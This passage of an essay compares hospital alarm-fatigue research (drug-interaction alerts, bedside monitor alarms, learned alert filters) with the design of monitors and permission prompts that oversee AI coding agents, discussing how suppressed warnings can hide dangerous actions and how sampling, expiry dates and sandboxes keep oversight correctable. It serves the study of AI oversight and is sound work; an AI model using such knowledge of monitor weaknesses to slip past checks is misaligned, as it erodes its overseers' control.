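Second reviews can also take a lot of expert time and change few decisions. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of their reviews, and doctors accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, so about 25 orders changed per 1,000 reviews. A second AI model could do most of this checking cheaply and send people only the doubtful cases.

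A hard block can include a way to appeal. Claude Code's hard denies already work a little like this, since a user who wants the forbidden action can leave auto mode, but nobody else reviews that decision. A company could instead require a colleague's approval, as Hokkaido requires a call to a pharmacist. A short delay does little harm to most coding work, but it matters more when an agent is repairing a crashed payment system, as it did for the Pennsylvania patient who needed the antibiotic. The person who hears appeals has to answer quickly, and someone should regularly check what harm the delays have caused.

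### When overrides should lead to escalation

Suppose that reviewers judge a share *q* of a warning's overrides to be inappropriate. Letting one of these actions go ahead does harm *L* on average, and blocking a justified action does harm *D*. If a hard stop would prevent all the overridden actions, replacing the ordinary warning with one reduces harm when

*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *D*

For the former hard stops that Edrees and colleagues studied, *q* was 99.5%. Restoring the block would be worthwhile unless delaying a justified order did more than 190 times as much harm as allowing an unjustified one. For the other high-priority alerts, *q* was about 31%, so a block would be worthwhile only if an unjustified order did at least 2.2 times as much harm as a delay. A quick appeal route reduces *D*, so it can make a block safe enough to use when it would otherwise be too dangerous.

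The override rate doesn't appear in this inequality, but it determines how many actions a hard stop affects. For a warning that appears 1,000 times, a hard stop affects 100 actions if people override 10% of the warnings and 900 if they override 90%. Escalating a heavily overridden warning therefore does the most good when the overrides are mistakes and the most damage when they are justified. Suppression is also most tempting at high override rates, and the rate alone isn't enough to decide whether to suppress a warning or escalate it.

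Someone has to review a sample of the overrides first. If most were mistakes and the danger is serious, the warning should become stronger. If most were responses to false alarms, the designers should correct the rule or consider dropping the warning. If people were already taking a precaution such as a blood test, a stronger interruption would only annoy them, and it would be better to make the precaution easier.

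Escalation also has to stay rare. Partners' hard stops stood out partly because they made up only 0.4% of the warnings in its primary care practices. If the Brigham's new software had automatically escalated every warning that doctors overrode more than 90% of the time, it would have blocked them over most of the drug interactions it found, many of them trivial. At Pennsylvania, the block covered only one pair of drugs, and its effect still weakened within months.

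A sample of overrides will often contain no examples of a very rare danger, however serious it is. If one override in 10,000 leads to a disaster, a review of 300 overrides has about a 3% chance of including one that did. Designers therefore have to base the strength of a warning about such a danger on the harm the action could do, rather than on the record of overrides.

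## What hospital alarm-reduction programmes changed

Hospitals have also cut the number of alarms that sound at the bedside, by 89% in one Boston unit. They did this mainly by finding out why alarms went off, and rarely by counting how often nurses ignored them.

### Why most bedside alarms need no action

A bedside monitor reads a patient's heartbeat through electrodes on the chest, and often tracks breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen. It sounds a parameter alarm when a measurement crosses a limit, such as a heart rate above 120 beats per minute. It sounds an arrhythmia alarm when its software detects an abnormal heart rhythm, and a technical alarm when something is wrong with the equipment, such as a loose electrode.

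*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm from the monitors of 461 adults in intensive care over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms. Most were silent messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Nurses on the research team checked 12,671 arrhythmia alarms and judged 88.8% false. Drew and colleagues attribute the high number of alarms to unsuitable settings, patients whose heartbeat is always irregular, and brief events that need no treatment, such as extra beats.

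An alarm can also be correct and still need no response. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed patients at a children's hospital and reviewed 2,445 alarms about their condition. They called an alarm valid if the monitor had measured the patient correctly, and actionable if it was valid and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation.

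| | Alarms | Valid | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, all types | 1,014 | 75.6% | 12.9% |
| Intensive care, heart rate | 194 | 95.4% | 1.0% |
| Ordinary ward, all types | 1,431 | 38.9% | 1.0% |
| Ordinary ward, blood oxygen | 590 | 24.4% | 1.9% |

Three quarters of the ward's oxygen alarms came from measurement errors, such as those caused by a child moving. A better signal would prevent many of these alarms. In intensive care, nearly all the heart-rate alarms were correct but almost none mattered, so a better signal would do little there and the hospital would need different alarm limits.

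A short delay before the alarm sounds also helps, because many readings return to normal by themselves. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* describes an intensive care unit that lowered its oxygen limit from 90% to 88% and lengthened the delay from 10 seconds to 15. *An investigation of sound levels on intensive care units* cites a 2009 estimate that a 19-second delay would remove 67% of the alarms that staff ignored or that had no effect.

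### The deaths that led to a safety requirement

On 8 April 2013 the Joint Commission (2013), which accredits US hospitals, warned them about alarm fatigue. Hospitals and other providers had reported 98 alarm-related events to it between January 2009 and June 2012, according to ECRI, a patient-safety organisation. Eighty patients died, 13 permanently lost some bodily function, and five needed extra care or a longer stay. A separate US Food and Drug Administration database listed more than 560 alarm-related deaths over about four years. The Joint Commission considers such events underreported, so the true numbers are probably higher.

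The Joint Commission warned that 85% to 99% of alarms need no clinical intervention, according to Becker's ASC's *Joint Commission Issues Alert on Medical Device Alarm Safety*. Health Data Management's *Joint Commission Issues Alert on Medical Device Alarm Fatigue* reports that staff may respond by turning down the volume, moving the limits outside the safe range or switching the alarm off. Developers respond similarly when they tire of prompts and allow every Python command.

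A safety goal, reprinted in AMN Healthcare's *Alarm Fatigue Pilot Shows More Technology Isn't Always the Answer*, followed in 2014. It required hospital leaders to make alarms a priority by July 2014 and choose the most important ones to manage by the end of the year. By January 2016, hospitals also had to train staff and have written policies, including on who may set an alarm to "off".

The requirement is still in force. In January 2026 the Joint Commission replaced its safety goals with a new set that added no requirements, according to OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025). The alarm section of the new set, *National Performance Goals* (2025), still requires hospitals to choose important alarms and write policies for them, in almost the same words, but it no longer has separate items on leadership and training.

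Hospitals must choose these alarms by considering the views of medical staff, the risk if nobody responds, whether the alarm is needed or only adds noise, the hospital's own incidents, and published guidance. The list does not include how often staff ignore an alarm, though that could be relevant to whether the alarm is needed. The Joint Commission also does not set a target for the number of alarms.

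### Boston Medical Center

Boston Medical Center formed a task force on heart-monitor alarms in October 2011. It ran its pilot in a cardiology unit where 28 monitored patients set off about 88,000 audible alarms a week, according to America's Essential Hospitals' *Sorting Sounds* (2014). That is roughly 450 per patient per day.

Nurses on the unit had to answer "crisis" alarms but not "warning" alarms. The task force widened the heart-rate limits so that only a rate below 45 or above 130 set off an alarm. It then reclassified heart-rate alarms and some rhythm alarms as crisis alarms. HealthExec's *Boston Medical Center innovation reduces alarm fatigue* reports that the task force also added a sound to the alarm for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm that had previously produced only a visual message. The task force removed the sound from alarms that clinicians considered insignificant.

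Nurses had needed a doctor's order to adjust a patient's alarm limits. ECRI reports that under the new rules, a nurse could make the change before getting the order if a second nurse agreed. The hospital also had staff replace electrodes every day.

Audible alarms in the unit fell by 89%, to 9,967 a week, or about 50 per patient per day. The share of nurses who found the noise acceptable rose from zero to 64%. The hospital then extended the new settings to all 310 of its heart-monitored beds outside intensive care, where alarms fell by 60%.

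During the expansion, the task force noticed that a fast heartbeat could set off two crisis alarms, one for "high heart rate" and one for "tachycardia", the medical term for the same thing. It collected data from ten units, studied how the manufacturer's software defined tachycardia, and presented a proposal to several clinical committees. The hospital then moved the tachycardia alarm to the lowest level, where it still appears in the patient's alarm history, and kept the high heart rate alarm at crisis level. Crisis alarms fell by 41%.

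A monitor that learned from nurses' responses might have silenced the old heart-rate warnings, because nurses were free to ignore them. The task force instead decided how fast or slow a patient's heart must beat before a nurse should come, and required nurses to respond at those rates.

### Johns Hopkins

The Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore began work on its alarms in 2006, and its staff needed two years to learn how to extract the right data. In one 12-day analysis they counted 58,764 alarms, about 350 per bed per day, according to the AAMI Foundation's *Using Data to Drive Alarm System Improvement Efforts* (2017). Some were plainly wrong, such as apnoea alarms (which mean that a patient has stopped breathing) for patients on ventilators.

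Maria Cvach, a nurse, and Adam Sapirstein, an intensive care doctor, went through about 300 default settings with the nurses and doctors who led each unit. For each alarm they asked, "When this alarm goes off, what do you do?" If the answer was nothing, they usually turned off the sound and left a message on the screen. Each unit's clinical managers made the final decision, and a few kept alarms that Cvach and Sapirstein thought unnecessary. The process took about ten months of weekly meetings. Alarms on six units fell by 24% to 74%.

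This comes close to muting whatever staff ignore, but it differs because Cvach and Sapirstein asked experienced people what an alarm was for. Those people could explain that they ignored it because the patient was on a ventilator, or admit that they should be answering it. A count of unanswered alarms would not distinguish between these cases.

In a separate pilot on two units, staff replaced the electrodes every day, because dried-out electrodes give a poor signal. The figures are alarms per bed per day:

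| Type of alarm | Medical unit, before | Medical unit, after | Cardiology unit, before | Cardiology unit, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 6.4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Warning | 49 | 26 | 18 | 10 |
| Advisory (lowest priority) | 113 | 54 | 162 | 87 |
| Technical | 15 | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| All | 183 | 97 | 195 | 106 |

Changing the electrodes daily removed nearly half of the alarms but hardly any of the crisis alarms. It is also the safest of the changes at either hospital, because a cleaner signal makes the monitor more accurate without making it more likely to miss a real emergency. Wider limits do remove some accurate alarms. In Boston, a heart rate of 125 no longer sets off an alarm, which the hospital accepted because its clinicians judged that nobody needed to respond.

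A later Johns Hopkins project tailored ST alarms to the patient. These alarms respond to a change in the heart's electrical signal that can mean the heart muscle is short of blood. In some patients, such as those with an active pacemaker, the change is an unreliable sign of this. Slides published by AAMI (2018), a medical-device association, list the conditions under which staff may turn ST alarms off. A patient with suspected heart disease and none of these conditions keeps the alarm, even if nurses have ignored hundreds of ST alarms from other patients on the unit.

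Audible alarms fell from about 500 to 200 per patient per day, but Andrew Currie, the hospital's director of clinical engineering, still considered 200 far too many. He said that alarm counts started "migrating back up" after each change.

### What makes nurses respond slowly

Bonafide and colleagues also used their films to test whether needless alarms slow nurses down. They timed how long a nurse took to enter the room or look in after a potentially critical alarm, using only alarms that sounded when no clinician was there. They then compared response times by the number of alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours that had needed no action:

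| Needless alarms in the past two hours | Response time in intensive care | Response time on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

These times come from a statistical model, and the raw ward data show a more mixed pattern. After 80 or more needless alarms, nurses answered half of the next alarms within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than the 9.8 minutes for patients with the fewest needless alarms. But a quarter of the alarms went unanswered for 57.6 minutes or more, compared with 17.8 minutes for patients with the fewest. The delay therefore came from some very late responses, while most responses were about as fast in both groups.

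The result could reflect either alarm fatigue or good judgement. A nurse who has just checked on a child after thirty false oxygen alarms has some reason to expect the next one to be false too. With only 36 nurses, the researchers couldn't adjust for how ill the patients were or how busy the nurses were.

The group repeated the work on a larger scale, filming 100 children and 38 nurses for 551 hours. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, and the number of needless alarms in the previous two hours no longer affected response time, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). Nurses took 5.5 minutes to respond if the patient had already had an alarm that needed intervention and 10.7 minutes otherwise. They took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms about lethal heart rhythms. Nurses with one patient took 3.5 minutes, compared with 10.6 for those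 with more than two.

Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* also reports that nurses answered the actionable alarms in under a minute on average, and cites this as evidence that they were good at predicting which alarms mattered. They probably were, though 50 alarms is a small sample. An alarm may also have been more likely to count as actionable if a nurse arrived in time to act on it.

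If nurses are good judges, their responses contain useful information, but much of it depends on what they know about each patient. A monitor that learned only that nurses are slow to answer oxygen alarms would also quieten the alarm for a child who had needed help an hour earlier, even though nurses answer that child's alarms sooner.

Newer studies also suggest that the number of alarms has a modest effect. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff typically confirmed high-severity alarms in 11 seconds and low-severity ones in 132. An extra 128 alarms an hour, which would roughly double the load at the two busier hospitals, was associated with staff taking one second longer to confirm high-severity alarms. For low-severity alarms, fewer than five extra alarms an hour were associated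 with the same delay. In *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care*, a survey of nurses in children's intensive care, alarm fatigue was only weakly correlated with the reasons nurses gave for missing care.

### How well the programmes demonstrate safety

The Boston hospital tracked patient outcomes as well as noise. During the pilot, code blues (calls for the resuscitation team) fell by half, and the hospital found no harm from missed alarms. But a unit with 28 monitored patients probably has few code blues in six weeks, so the fall could easily be due to chance. The hospital hadn't recorded any deaths from alarm failures before the pilot either, according to WAMC's *Silencing Many Hospital Alarms Leads To Better Health Care* (2014), so the absence of deaths afterwards is weak evidence of improvement.

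ECRI also repeats the hospital's statement that there had been no code blues or incident reports in any of its heart-monitored medical and surgical units since the pilot. The hospital probably meant events connected with alarms, because 310 beds are unlikely to go several years without any code blue or incident report. Even alarm-related events could be undercounted, because staff reporting an emergency in which no alarm sounded may not think to connect it with alarms.

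At Johns Hopkins, Sapirstein's team asked clinicians whether the new settings had missed any events, and he said that none had fallen "through the cracks" since the changes. But when Johns Hopkins researchers registered a randomised trial of altered settings, *Effect of Altered Alarm Settings on Patient Adverse Events*, they wrote that harm after the earlier cuts "was not rigorously studied". Their pilot trial enrolled 22 patients, far too few to detect a rare harm.

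Recent reports from children's hospitals are encouraging but have similar limits. Philips, which makes patient monitors, summarises a 2025 study in which alarms fell by 75% in an intensive care unit and 82% in a cardiac unit (Philips, 2026). Two years later they were still down 74%, with no increase in code blues or emergency transfers to intensive care. Philips (2026) also describes an earlier programme that cut alarm notifications from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day with no change in emergency calls. Keeping alarms down for two years answers Currie's worry, but a before-and-after study can't rule out that other improvements in care hid some harm.

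Nasirmoghadas, Salimi Akinabadi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 75 nurses in two intensive care units to measure how ventilator alarm management affected the number of alarms and the nurses' alarm fatigue. Even if both fell, that would not show whether patients were as safe. In *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) found that new default settings and a standard training session were not enough to improve alarm fatigue in a Texas intensive care unit.

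*Inpatient-Derived Vital Sign Parameters Implementation* describes a children's unit that based new heart-rate and breathing limits on data from patients like its own. Alarms fell by 21%. The researchers then checked patients' readings from the 57 rapid response calls and eight breathing emergencies that followed against both sets of limits. Every patient who would have been outside the old limits was also outside the new ones. This doesn't show whether the old limits would have triggered an alarm earlier, when there was more time to help. But it tests the new limits on the cases that matter most, which makes the smaller fall in alarms more reassuring than Boston's 89%.

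### The same repairs for an AI monitor

An AI monitor that warns about too many harmless actions may be missing information, like a bedside monitor that sounds an apnoea alarm for a patient on a ventilator. Claude Code's classifier can't distinguish a job ID that an agent looked up from one it made up. The program could attach a record showing that the ID came from the agent's search a minute earlier, without passing on any web page or file text. The list of trusted servers and repositories that Claude Code offers to draft helps in the same way. Supplying missing information can reduce false alarms without raising the threshold for a warning, so long as the agent can't write the record itself.

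An AI monitor could run a brief check before warning, which could serve the same purpose as the 15-second delay. An agent's command can usually be held until the check is done, whereas a patient's condition can worsen while a hospital monitor waits. For example, before warning about a command to delete a folder, the AI monitor could list the files and skip the warning if the agent had created all of them in the last ten minutes. The check should look for a specific fact that makes the action safe. A general second opinion is riskier, since Anthropic's second stage cut false alarms but also let more dangerous actions through.

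Designers can also reduce the number of actions that need a warning. Hospitals do something similar when they take low-risk patients off heart monitors. *Indication‐specific event rates among hospitalized patients undergoing continuous cardiac monitoring* cites a study of low-risk patients with chest pain, in which monitoring changed the care of 0.2% while producing 4.7 alarms an hour. A few such patients may still be in danger after the monitoring stops, but restricting what an AI agent can access can remove the danger itself. For example, an agent that can only read a copy of the customer database can't delete the live one, so nobody needs a warning about it. The sandbox in OpenAI's Codex already works this way.

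Narrow permissions can also cause problems, since the agent will sometimes need access it lacks. If it has to ask every few minutes, the developer will be tempted to grant everything at once. Designers can use the approval log to find prompts worth examining. Fifty approvals for the same test command might lead them to let that command run inside a sandbox with no network access and no passwords. They could then remove the prompt because the command could do less damage, and this would be safe even if the developer had approved all fifty requests without reading them.

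## Who decides that a warning can go: committees and learned filters

After designers have fixed faulty rules and restricted what an agent can access, someone must still decide whether people need to see each remaining warning. Hospitals have hidden warnings because experts agreed they were useless, software predicted that doctors would override them, or a patient's record showed that they didn't apply.

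### Twenty-four clinicians and 24 alerts

At the Erasmus University Medical Center, doctors overrode 1,963 drug interaction alerts in October 2005, and 24 kinds of alert made up 72% of them. For *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) individually interviewed six internists, six cardiologists, six surgeons and six hospital pharmacists, and asked whether the hospital could safely turn off each of these 24 kinds for everyone.

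No alert had unanimous support for removal, and the highest vote was 13 of 24. These are the votes on the four alerts that doctors overrode most:

| Alert | Overrides in the month | Internists | Cardiologists | Surgeons | Pharmacists | Total for removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE inhibitor (for blood pressure) with a diuretic | 312 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Selective beta-blocker (for the heart) with insulin | 160 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 13 |
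| Two drugs that prolong the QT interval | 154 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ACE inhibitor with a potassium-sparing diuretic | 112 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat measured on a heart tracing, and lengthening it too far can set off a dangerous rhythm. Doctors had overridden the alert for this risk 154 times in a month, yet nobody wanted to remove it. A filter that used override counts would have ranked it near the top for removal.

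Across all 24 alerts, those that doctors overrode more often received more votes for removal (a rank correlation of 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The votes did not correlate with the interaction's severity rating in the Dutch national drug database. Van der Sijs and colleagues suspect that frequent alerts had become familiar, since people often called an alert "well known" and rarely mentioned how many times it appeared. Because the experts' opinions were not fully independent of the override log, a hospital that asks a committee to confirm conclusions drawn from override data may be counting some of the same evidence twice.

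The result also depends heavily on who is asked. Pharmacists voted for removal in 44% of their judgements and surgeons in 3%. All six pharmacists would have dropped two alerts in the most serious class, both about drug combinations that can raise a patient's potassium, so a committee of pharmacists would have removed them. Internists and cardiologists said that they check potassium routinely, but surgeons admitted that they don't. Surgical patients therefore needed the alerts, and no surgeon voted to drop either one.

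Some of the reasons people gave were poor. On 33 occasions they said an alert needed no action or that they never acted on it, which only restates the override. The reason "well known" is not much better, because people also make mistakes with things they know. Van der Sijs and colleagues cite a British study in which 57% of prescribing errors came from carrying out a sound plan wrongly, for instance after an interruption.

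### An expert cut that missed half the patients at risk

In May 2007, the editors of the national database reduced the number of drugs that triggered the QT alert from 30 to 20. They relied on published research and expert discussion, and didn't measure what happened to patients.

Van der Sijs tested the new rule on 49 patients whose doctors had overridden the alert in 2006 and who had heart tracings from before and after. Fifteen of them were at risk because the interval had passed 500 milliseconds or lengthened by more than 60 milliseconds. The new rule would have cut the alerts from 49 to 23, but it would have missed eight of the 15 patients at risk. Of the alerts it kept, 30% concerned patients at risk, compared with 31% under the old rule, which is about what the experts would have achieved by removing alerts at random.

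The sample was small, and doctors may have been more likely to order tracings for patients they were already worried about. A long QT interval also rarely leads to the dangerous rhythm. But the tracings, unlike the override log or the experts, gave van der Sijs a measurement of the danger that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the alert.

### The intensive care trial

Experts seem to have done better in a later Dutch project, where they judged alerts only for intensive care. Staff there watch patients continuously, so they can accept some drug combinations that would be too risky elsewhere. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) describes plans for a national panel of intensive care doctors and hospital pharmacists, who would fill in a questionnaire and then meet. The panel would keep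 an alert if staff should always avoid the combination, or if it required monitoring that intensive care patients don't already get. *Potential drug-drug interactions in the intensive care* (Bakker, 2023) reports that 40% of the assessed interactions turned out not to matter there.

Nine intensive care units then switched to the chosen alerts in random order, in a stepped-wedge trial that compared periods before and after each switch. The 9,887 patients received an average of 35.6 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations before the switch and 26.2 after it. This is a fall of 26%, or 12% after adjusting for differences between units and between patients (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). Bakker also found that staff monitored patients better and that stays in intensive care became shorter.

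Of all the hospital evidence, this trial comes closest to showing that a hospital can hide alerts and end up with safer prescribing, but it didn't test hiding alerts alone. Four of the nine units had no interaction alerts beforehand, so the trial gave them more warnings. Under the plan, every unit also received training and two reports comparing its use of interacting drugs with other units'. The 12% figure combines all nine units, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing alerts.

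The main outcome also counted only the combinations that the panel considered high-risk. If the panel wrongly dropped the alert for a combination, prescriptions of it could rise without affecting the 12%. The shorter stays are some reassurance, but a rare injury would hardly change the average stay.

Still, the trial used expert judgement sensibly. The panel could choose different lists for surgeons and cardiologists, and it judged alerts by what monitoring the patient would receive, which is a better criterion than whether an alert is annoying. Each unit also had a pilot month in which it could ask for an alert back. Companies that run AI agents could similarly set separate lists for a test environment and the live product, and let the people responsible for each decide what to keep.

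### Predicting the click

A committee can't examine every combination of drug, patient and doctor, so researchers have trained software to sort the alerts. In *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues (2024) found ten studies of such systems. Hospitals had put two of them into practice, and no study had validated its system on outside data.

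One of the ten came from University of Utah Health. Its developers collected 3,481,634 medication alerts from 2019, along with 751 features, including characteristics of the patient, the order and the prescriber. They trained several models to predict which alerts users would ignore. After talking to doctors and pharmacists, they decided that the filter could hide at most 1% of the alerts that users would have accepted (a sensitivity of 0.99). With that limit, the best model would reduce the total number of alerts by 54.1%, and users had accepted 19.2% of the alerts it would still show (its precision).

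If those rates held for the whole year, the number of useful alerts lost would be:

- alerts still shown: 3,481,634 × 0.459 ≈ 1,598,000
- accepted alerts among them: 1,598,000 × 0.192 ≈ 306,800
- accepted alerts in total: 306,800 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 309,900
- accepted alerts hidden: 309,900 − 306,800 ≈ 3,100

The filter would hide almost 1.9 million alerts, of which users would have accepted only about 3,100, or one in 600. It predicts what people click very well. Hiding some of those 3,100 might not be a loss, since Park and colleagues found that doctors often "accept" an alert and then enter the same order again.

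But the developers tested the filter against whether users had accepted each alert, which is a poor measure of danger. If users had been wrong to override just 1% of the hidden alerts, the filter would be hiding nearly 19,000 more warnings about real dangers, six times as many as the 3,100. Its test score would be the same, because each wrong override counts in the data as a correct decision to hide the alert.

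People were already overriding those 19,000 warnings, so hiding them would do little new harm at first, but the hospital could no longer find the mistakes and present the warnings better. Slight and colleagues judged almost a third of the overrides they sampled inappropriate. They sampled the prescribers who overrode most, but even so, 1% is not an excessive assumption.

A learned system can instead look for errors directly. Four of the ten studies that Graafsma and colleagues reviewed took this approach, two of them with a commercial product called MedAware. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that Sheba Medical Center in Israel found MedAware produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than its older rule-based system, and that MedAware's alerts caused over eight times as many prescribing changes. The eightfold figure is probably per alert. If so,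 the old system still prompted about twelve times as many changes in total, and a hospital that switched it off might lose many of them. Graafsma and colleagues list MedAware at Sheba as an addition to the regular system.

In a study at two Boston medical centres, the existing software would not have produced 68.2% of MedAware's alerts, and reviewers found 79.7% of a sample clinically valid. A filter trained on overrides could not have found those cases, because it can only keep or remove warnings the existing software already gives.

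### Turning predictions into suggestions

Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center also predicted overrides but used the predictions differently. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* covers 2,991,823 alerts, of which users accepted 12.3%. The best model predicted 91.2% of the responses correctly, but a program that always predicted an override would have been correct about 88% of the time. At its standard setting, the model identified only 44% of the alerts that users accepted. Similarly, a program that always predicted approval for Claude Code's permission prompts would nearly always be right but would never identify a dangerous command.

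The researchers used software to turn the model's predictions into readable rules about when users were less likely to accept an alert. Vanderbilt University Medical Center gives the example of a rule that users seldom accept a reminder about breast cancer screening if the patient is in hospice care. A doctor can immediately see why that reminder is pointless, add an exception for hospice patients, and keep the reminder for everyone else.

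The software produced 1,727 suggestions that passed strict statistical tests. Of these, 76 matched changes that the hospital's staff later made by hand, and interviews with clinicians supported another 20. Those 96 changes would have removed 9.3% of all alerts. The other 1,631 suggestions weren't necessarily bad, since staff may not have got round to them. But if a filter had applied all 1,727 automatically, 94% of its changes would have had no support except that people tended to dismiss the alert. The 96 supported changes aren't proven safe either, because the hospital's staff could have made the same mistakes as the software.

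Some of the readable rules also showed that users dismissed an alert because of problems with workflow, education or staffing, so the hospital could fix the problem and keep the alert. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a similar review by people at the Mayo Clinic, where four of the eight alerts that contributed most to overrides existed to meet regulations. A filter that used only override data would have had no information about this legal reason to keep them.

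### Facts that make a warning unnecessary

The most overridden of the 24 alerts at Erasmus warned about combining an ACE inhibitor with a diuretic. Starting an ACE inhibitor in a patient who already takes a diuretic can cause a severe drop in blood pressure, so the doctor should begin with a low dose. The doctor doesn't need this precaution when adding a diuretic for a patient who already takes an ACE inhibitor. The national database recorded which order was dangerous, but the hospital's software couldn't use that information and showed the alert in both cases.

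Most of the overrides were therefore justified. But when van der Sijs gave doctors the dangerous version in a simulation, most of them handled it wrongly. She thinks they had probably learned to do so from the many harmless alerts. Turning the alert off would have made that mistake permanent. A rule that checked which drug came first would have removed most of the alerts and kept the ones that mattered.

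In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) examined 101,492 allergy alerts from one year at a large hospital in Alabama. Doctors overrode 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% of the alerts were for the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest were for related drugs. In 70% of cases, the patient had received the prescribed drug before. The researchers conclude that the hospital could potentially suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts because the patient had tolerated the drug.

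The lower figure is much safer than the higher one. The 52% are alerts for patients who had received the drug after the hospital recorded the allergy. The other 18% are alerts for patients who had received it only before then, so in some cases that dose may have caused the allergic reaction. Even for the 52%, the records show only that a nurse gave the drug, not that the patient was fine afterwards. Masud and colleagues acknowledge that doctors at the hospital may override most alerts out of habit, so an earlier dose may itself have followed a careless override. Before suppressing an alert, the hospital should check that the patient had no reaction to the earlier dose.

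With that check, a past dose is far better evidence than a past override. Doctors overrode 98.9% of the alerts for drugs the patient had received before and 98.8% of the others. They overrode 98.5% of the alerts for recorded reactions that could be life-threatening and 98.9% of those for milder reactions. A filter using only override rates could hardly have distinguished these groups, although they were easy to tell apart using the patients' records.

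The equivalent for a coding agent would be that the same command has already run in the same project without doing damage. The same catch applies, because a record that a command ran doesn't show that it did no harm. The script behind the command may also have changed since. A monitor could skip the prompt only while the script is identical to a version somebody has checked. That rule would be narrower than the allow-rules many Claude Code users write.

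Sometimes too little is known to correct an alert. Age, sex, potassium levels and kidney function all affect the risk from QT-prolonging drugs, and the Erasmus software had at least the patients' age and sex. But van der Sijs points out that nobody knew how much each factor added to the risk, so nobody could write a reliable rule. In such cases, the hospital has to keep the alert or collect the missing knowledge first. When enough is known, correcting an alert is usually better than removing it. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* recommends refining 14 alerts and turning off only four. Together, these changes would eliminate 32% of the irrelevant alerts it identified.

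### How a filter's mistake becomes permanent

Another problem with a filter that keeps learning from overrides is that it controls which overrides it will see next. Suppose one type of warning appears 1,000 times a month and 50 of those cases are dangerous. Rested reviewers would stop 30 of the 50, and tired reviewers would stop five. For simplicity, assume that both override every false alarm and that the filter hides any type of warning that people heed less than 1% of the time.

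1. The reviewers are tired. They heed five of the 1,000 warnings, or 0.5%.
2. The filter treats the 995 overrides as evidence that the warning is useless, including the 45 that were mistakes.
3. It hides the warning. All 50 dangerous actions now go ahead each month, which is only five more than before.
4. With fewer warnings to read, the reviewers recover, as supporters of suppression expect. They would now stop 30 of the 50 dangers and heed 3% of the warnings, well above the filter's limit.
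5. Nobody sees the warning, so nobody heeds it. The filter's estimate stays at 0.5%.

With the warning suppressed, people now miss 30 preventable dangers a month, but the estimate from the filter's data is five. The estimate is furthest off when suppression works as intended, because the data came from tired people and suppression has left them rested. More of the same data won't correct it, since the filter gets no new responses to this warning while it is suppressed.

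A designer could make this worse by counting every hidden warning that led to no complaint as a success. The filter's confidence would then rise each month even though nobody had checked the hidden warnings. Hedwig, the coding agent that runs familiar actions silently, partly addresses this problem by listing those actions for its developer at the end of the session. But a developer too tired to read the prompts may not read the summary either.

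### Keeping the errors correctable

The simplest remedy is to keep showing a small random sample of the hidden warnings. If the filter showed 5% of them, people would see 50 a month instead of 1,000. Over six months, rested reviewers would heed about nine of the 300 they saw, compared with one or two if the old estimate of 0.5% were still right. The filter could restore the warning based on that difference. The sample has to be random, because if the filter showed only the cases where its predictions were uncertain, reviewers would never see its high-confidence mistakes.

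Displaying a random sample of warnings provides new responses but doesn't make them more accurate. If the reviewers are still tired, they will override the sampled warnings too, and those overrides will seem to confirm the filter's decisions. The filter therefore also needs labels from people whose clicks didn't train it. A rested expert who examined the same 300 warnings would find about 15 real dangers. For AI agents, a company could send the sample to a colleague with time to investigate, without interrupting the developer.

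Some labels can come from records. Under the plan for the intensive care trial, a risky combination would count as appropriately handled if the data showed that staff had taken one of the recommended precautions, such as a blood test or a heart tracing. Software can check that for thousands of patients. A coding monitor could check whether a backup existed before a deletion, or whether somebody soon restored the deleted files. Records like these will miss some harm, but their accuracy doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention.

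A suppression should also have an expiry date, after which the warning returns unless someone renews it. At the Mayo Clinic, people who propose a new alert have traditionally had to report on its value within three months, and hospitals could apply the same rule to alerts they remove. Expiry dates matter because circumstances change quickly. In April 2023, overrides suddenly rose sharply for a Mayo alert that tells staff when a patient lacks the right isolation precautions for an infection. Investigators found no fault in the alert's logic, but the clinic had just ended universal masking for COVID-19. A filter trained before that month would have learned from conditions that no longer existed. For an AI agent, a new model or new access to a live system is a good reason to end old suppressions early.

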